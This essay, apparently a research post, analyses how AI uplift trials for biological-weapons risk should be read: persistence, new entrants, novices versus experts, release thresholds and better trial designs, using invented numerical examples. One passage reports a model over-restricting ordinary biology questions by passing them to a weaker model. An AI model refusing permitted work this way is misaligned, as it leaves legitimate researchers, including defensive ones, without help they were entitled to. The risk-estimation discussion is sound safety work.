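If an analyst applied a correctly measured uplift from a 32-hour trial to all 100 people, they would predict 1.6 extra successes. That is about half the true figure, so it is a valid minimum for the group, although the trial's uplift is too high for the person who gives 400 hours. A 200-hour trial would predict 18 extra successes, almost six times the true figure. A trial matched to the group's average effort, about 51 hours, would predict 2.5, which is closer but still wrong because uplift doesn't rise linearly with hours.

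The 32-hour trial gives a valid minimum here only because some attackers are in the middle of the curve. If the nine people who give 200 hours gave 400 instead, AI would add 1.5 successes rather than 3.1, and the trial's prediction of 1.6 would be slightly too high. The group would also be more dangerous, with 11.3 expected successes without AI. Nobody knows how persistence is distributed among real attackers, because the known cases are mostly people who kept going.

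### People who start only because of AI

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, which leaves out people who would try only with AI. They say their assumptions can be made conservative, but raising the number of attempts to include these people isn't enough. The formula would still subtract the successes these people would have had if they had tried without AI, even though they wouldn't have tried.

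If N₀ people would try without AI and N₁ would try with it, and all of them work equally hard, then

added successes = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

People who would have tried anyway add their uplift, p₁ − p₀, to the risk, where p₁ is the chance of success with AI and p₀ is the chance without it. New entrants add their full assisted performance, p₁, because they would not have tried without AI.

Suppose the invented population also includes ten people who would each spend 170 hours, but only if they had at least a 50% chance of success. By saving them 30 hours, AI raises their chance from 32% to 50%, so all ten start when none would have otherwise. This adds five expected successes, more than AI adds among the original hundred people. The same saving adds only 0.0035 expected successes for the person who spends 400 hours. A time saving can therefore raise total risk substantially while barely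 changing the most committed attacker's chance of success.

Treating the trial result as a minimum works well for new entrants like these. A 170-hour trial would measure an uplift of 18 points, while each new entrant adds 50 points. But this holds only if they work about as hard as the trial's participants, and people who start because a task looks easy may be the first to give up. If these ten stopped after 32 hours, each would have a 3% chance of success, and together they would add only 0.3 expected successes.

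An ordinary trial can't measure how many more people would attempt a task because AI made it easier, since everyone in the trial has already agreed to attempt it. Researchers could instead offer a prize for a difficult but harmless project, randomly vary whether the offer includes AI, and count how many people take it up. That would show how strongly easier work attracts people, but not how many of them would ever consider an attack.

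### Many novices or a few experts

How much the most committed attackers matter also depends on how many of them there are. In a forum discussion of the laboratory trial, one reader defended the focus on novices with a rough calculation. If one person in a million wants to kill millions of people, that is about 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the country's 200,000 biology PhDs.

The original post's writer, who sees expert uplift as an early warning, replied that an expert's attempt would also do more damage on average and that the people behind the best-known biological attacks had scientific training.

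On the reader's numbers, would-be attackers without a biology PhD outnumber those with one by 1,500 to one. Even if AI took every expert from certain failure to certain success, it would add 0.2 expected successes. Raising the novices' success rate by 0.07 percentage points would add as many. If an expert's attack did 100 times as much harm as a novice's, the novices' rate would have to rise by 6.7 points to add as much harm. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for uplift on the three core tasks ran from −9.9 to 6.9 points, which includes both figures. The trial therefore couldn't show which group AI makes more dangerous, even if its tasks perfectly represented an attack.

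The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. Experts may be more or less likely than other people to want to carry out an attack, and few of the 300 might ever make a serious attempt. If novices account for most of the added harm, trials of novices at least test people with the right level of skill, and an error about experts has little effect on the total. But such trials are a poor basis for the estimate if experts account for most of the added harm, whether or not anyone calls the results a minimum.

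### Is the minimum reading the cautious choice?

Given this uncertainty, a policy of treating trial results as a minimum for what attackers gain might be defensible, even if the assumption isn't always true. The main premise, from SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, is that wrongly ruling out a biological danger does far more harm than wrongly suspecting one. SecureBio also warns that a trial with slightly the wrong participants, difficulty or duration can miss real uplift, and that readers may take the result to mean there is no risk.

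Treating a trial result as a minimum does guard against that mistake, because someone who reads a null result as "at least zero" knows that the true uplift could be much higher. But a minimum of zero gives no reason to add safeguards, so this reading influences decisions most when a trial finds a large uplift. In those cases, it can misdirect effort.

Suppose officials can either block all AI help to the original hundred attackers or tighten checks on laboratory supplies, but not both. In this example, the tighter checks would halve every attacker's chance of success.

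| | True figures | If the 200-hour trial's uplift applied to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes with AI | 9.9 | 24.7 |
| Prevented by blocking AI help | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| Prevented by tighter checks | 4.9 | 12.4 |

Officials who applied the trial's figure to everyone would block AI help, leaving 6.8 expected successful attacks, whereas tighter checks would have left 4.9. Overestimating what AI adds isn't cautious when it diverts money from a measure that would stop more attacks.

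Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at launch the model passed almost all biology questions to a less capable one. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules, which cut these handovers by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions such as how to interpret a lab result. Virology and toxicology stayed restricted, although people need them for defence too. Developing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen. Anthropic reduces this problem by offering the same model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

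Nothing suggests that the original restrictions came from treating a trial result as a minimum, so this case shows only the harm that excessive caution can do. Clymer and colleagues warn more generally that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

A better way to be cautious is to estimate the uplift as accurately as possible and then account for which error would be more harmful. If releasing a dangerous model without restrictions would do 1,000 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restriction is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%. This approach lets a developer be as cautious as it likes without assuming that determined attackers gain at least as much as volunteers did.

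### How much weight trials carry in release decisions

Anthropic's 2026 system cards suggest that developers already rely heavily on judgement. In June, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, and the threshold for new weapons if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether the model met the threshold for known weapons, but treated it as if it did. It judged that the model did not meet the threshold for new weapons, but still restricted access to its advanced biology abilities.

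The trials behind these judgements were very small. One compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. If the outcome had been pass or fail, a statistically significant gain would have required at least six of the seven to pass and all three internet-only chemists to fail. In another trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario and reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

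The strongest evidence about new weapons came from a defensive exercise in which every team had AI. Biologists paired with AI experts had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but they had not seen anyone attempt it unaided. Their estimate is also only of time saved, and a state laboratory with a year to work might have eventually reached the same result without AI.

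A similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how a time limit can make a time saving look like a new ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants thought one task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. Both could be right, since 15 working days is about 120 hours, and the task may have been impossible within 16 hours but quite possible for someone with a free month. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have crossed it.

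The wording of the threshold has also caused problems. In April, the threshold for new weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already included many models, because they make people more productive in general. By June, the threshold was instead based on whether a model could replace scarce specialists. The new wording fits the problem better, because a team can often make up for lost productivity by working longer, but may be unable to recruit one of the few people with the right expertise.

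In September, Anthropic explained that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Biology experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it zero. These scores compare the model's advice with what a person could get from textbooks or a specialist, so they don't measure how much it raises anyone's chance of success. An outside review agreed that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but objected that the decision depended on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no third party had checked it.

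Larger trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. According to METR, the eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new frontier models during it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every model. This would work only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not work for models that anyone can download.

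SecureBio likewise hopes that a few good trials could be used to calibrate much cheaper tests. But a test calibrated against an eight-week trial would predict uplift for people who work for eight weeks. A developer who used it to estimate uplift for more determined attackers would again be assuming that the result is a minimum.

### Trials that would test the minimum reading

The most direct test is to randomise effort as well as AI access. Some people in each group might get 40 hours, others 150 and others 400. If uplift shrank as people got more time, trial results could not be treated as a minimum for what attackers gain. Researchers could also offer a random subset a large bonus for finishing, since attackers may differ from volunteers in how hard they concentrate as well as how long they work.

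The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. With two time budgets and success rates near 50%, a trial would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point change in uplift, and more than 3,000 to detect a 10-point change. Computer tasks are therefore a better place to start than laboratory work, because they are cheaper to run and researchers can often score them automatically.

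A trial could also have its control group keep working until the group stopped improving. This would supply the missing figure for how often persistent people succeed without AI. That figure would stay useful longer than most uplift results because it doesn't depend on any AI model.

Researchers would have to avoid stopping too soon. On the logistic curve, unaided success rises only from 1.5% at 32 hours to 2.9% at 60 hours, which in a small trial would look as if people had stopped improving. It would be better to continue until people had also stopped making progress on the intermediate steps. Participants would need enough pay to stay, because a control group can also appear to level off when its members lose interest.

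Both groups should have realistic outside help. One suggestion in the forum discussion was to give everyone all the tools a real attacker would use and withhold only the AI from the control group. For a harmless task, this help could include online forums and hired advisers. However, some advisers will use AI themselves, and ordinary software increasingly has it built in, so the control group may get AI help indirectly. Researchers would need to record how often this happened and decide whether an attacker without the model would have the same help.

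Finally, trials should report assisted performance, success uplift and time saved separately, because each has a different use in a risk estimate.

| Result | What it helps to estimate | When it is a minimum for more persistent people |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | Successes among new entrants | If more effort never lowers the chance of success |
| Success uplift | Extra successes among people who would try anyway | If uplift doesn't fall as effort rises |
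| Time saved | How many people start, and how often they try | If the saving doesn't shrink as effort rises |

A trial with several time budgets could measure assisted performance, success uplift and time saved. If both groups' success rates are plotted against hours worked, the AI group's curve shows its assisted performance. The vertical gap between the two curves is the success uplift, and the horizontal gap is the time saved.

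The report should also include the control group's success rate. An uplift of 3.9 points on the logistic curve could come from people who have worked 70 hours and nearly all failed, or from people who have worked 300 hours and nearly all succeeded. Another 50 hours would multiply the uplift by about 2.7 in the first group and cut it by about two-thirds in the second.
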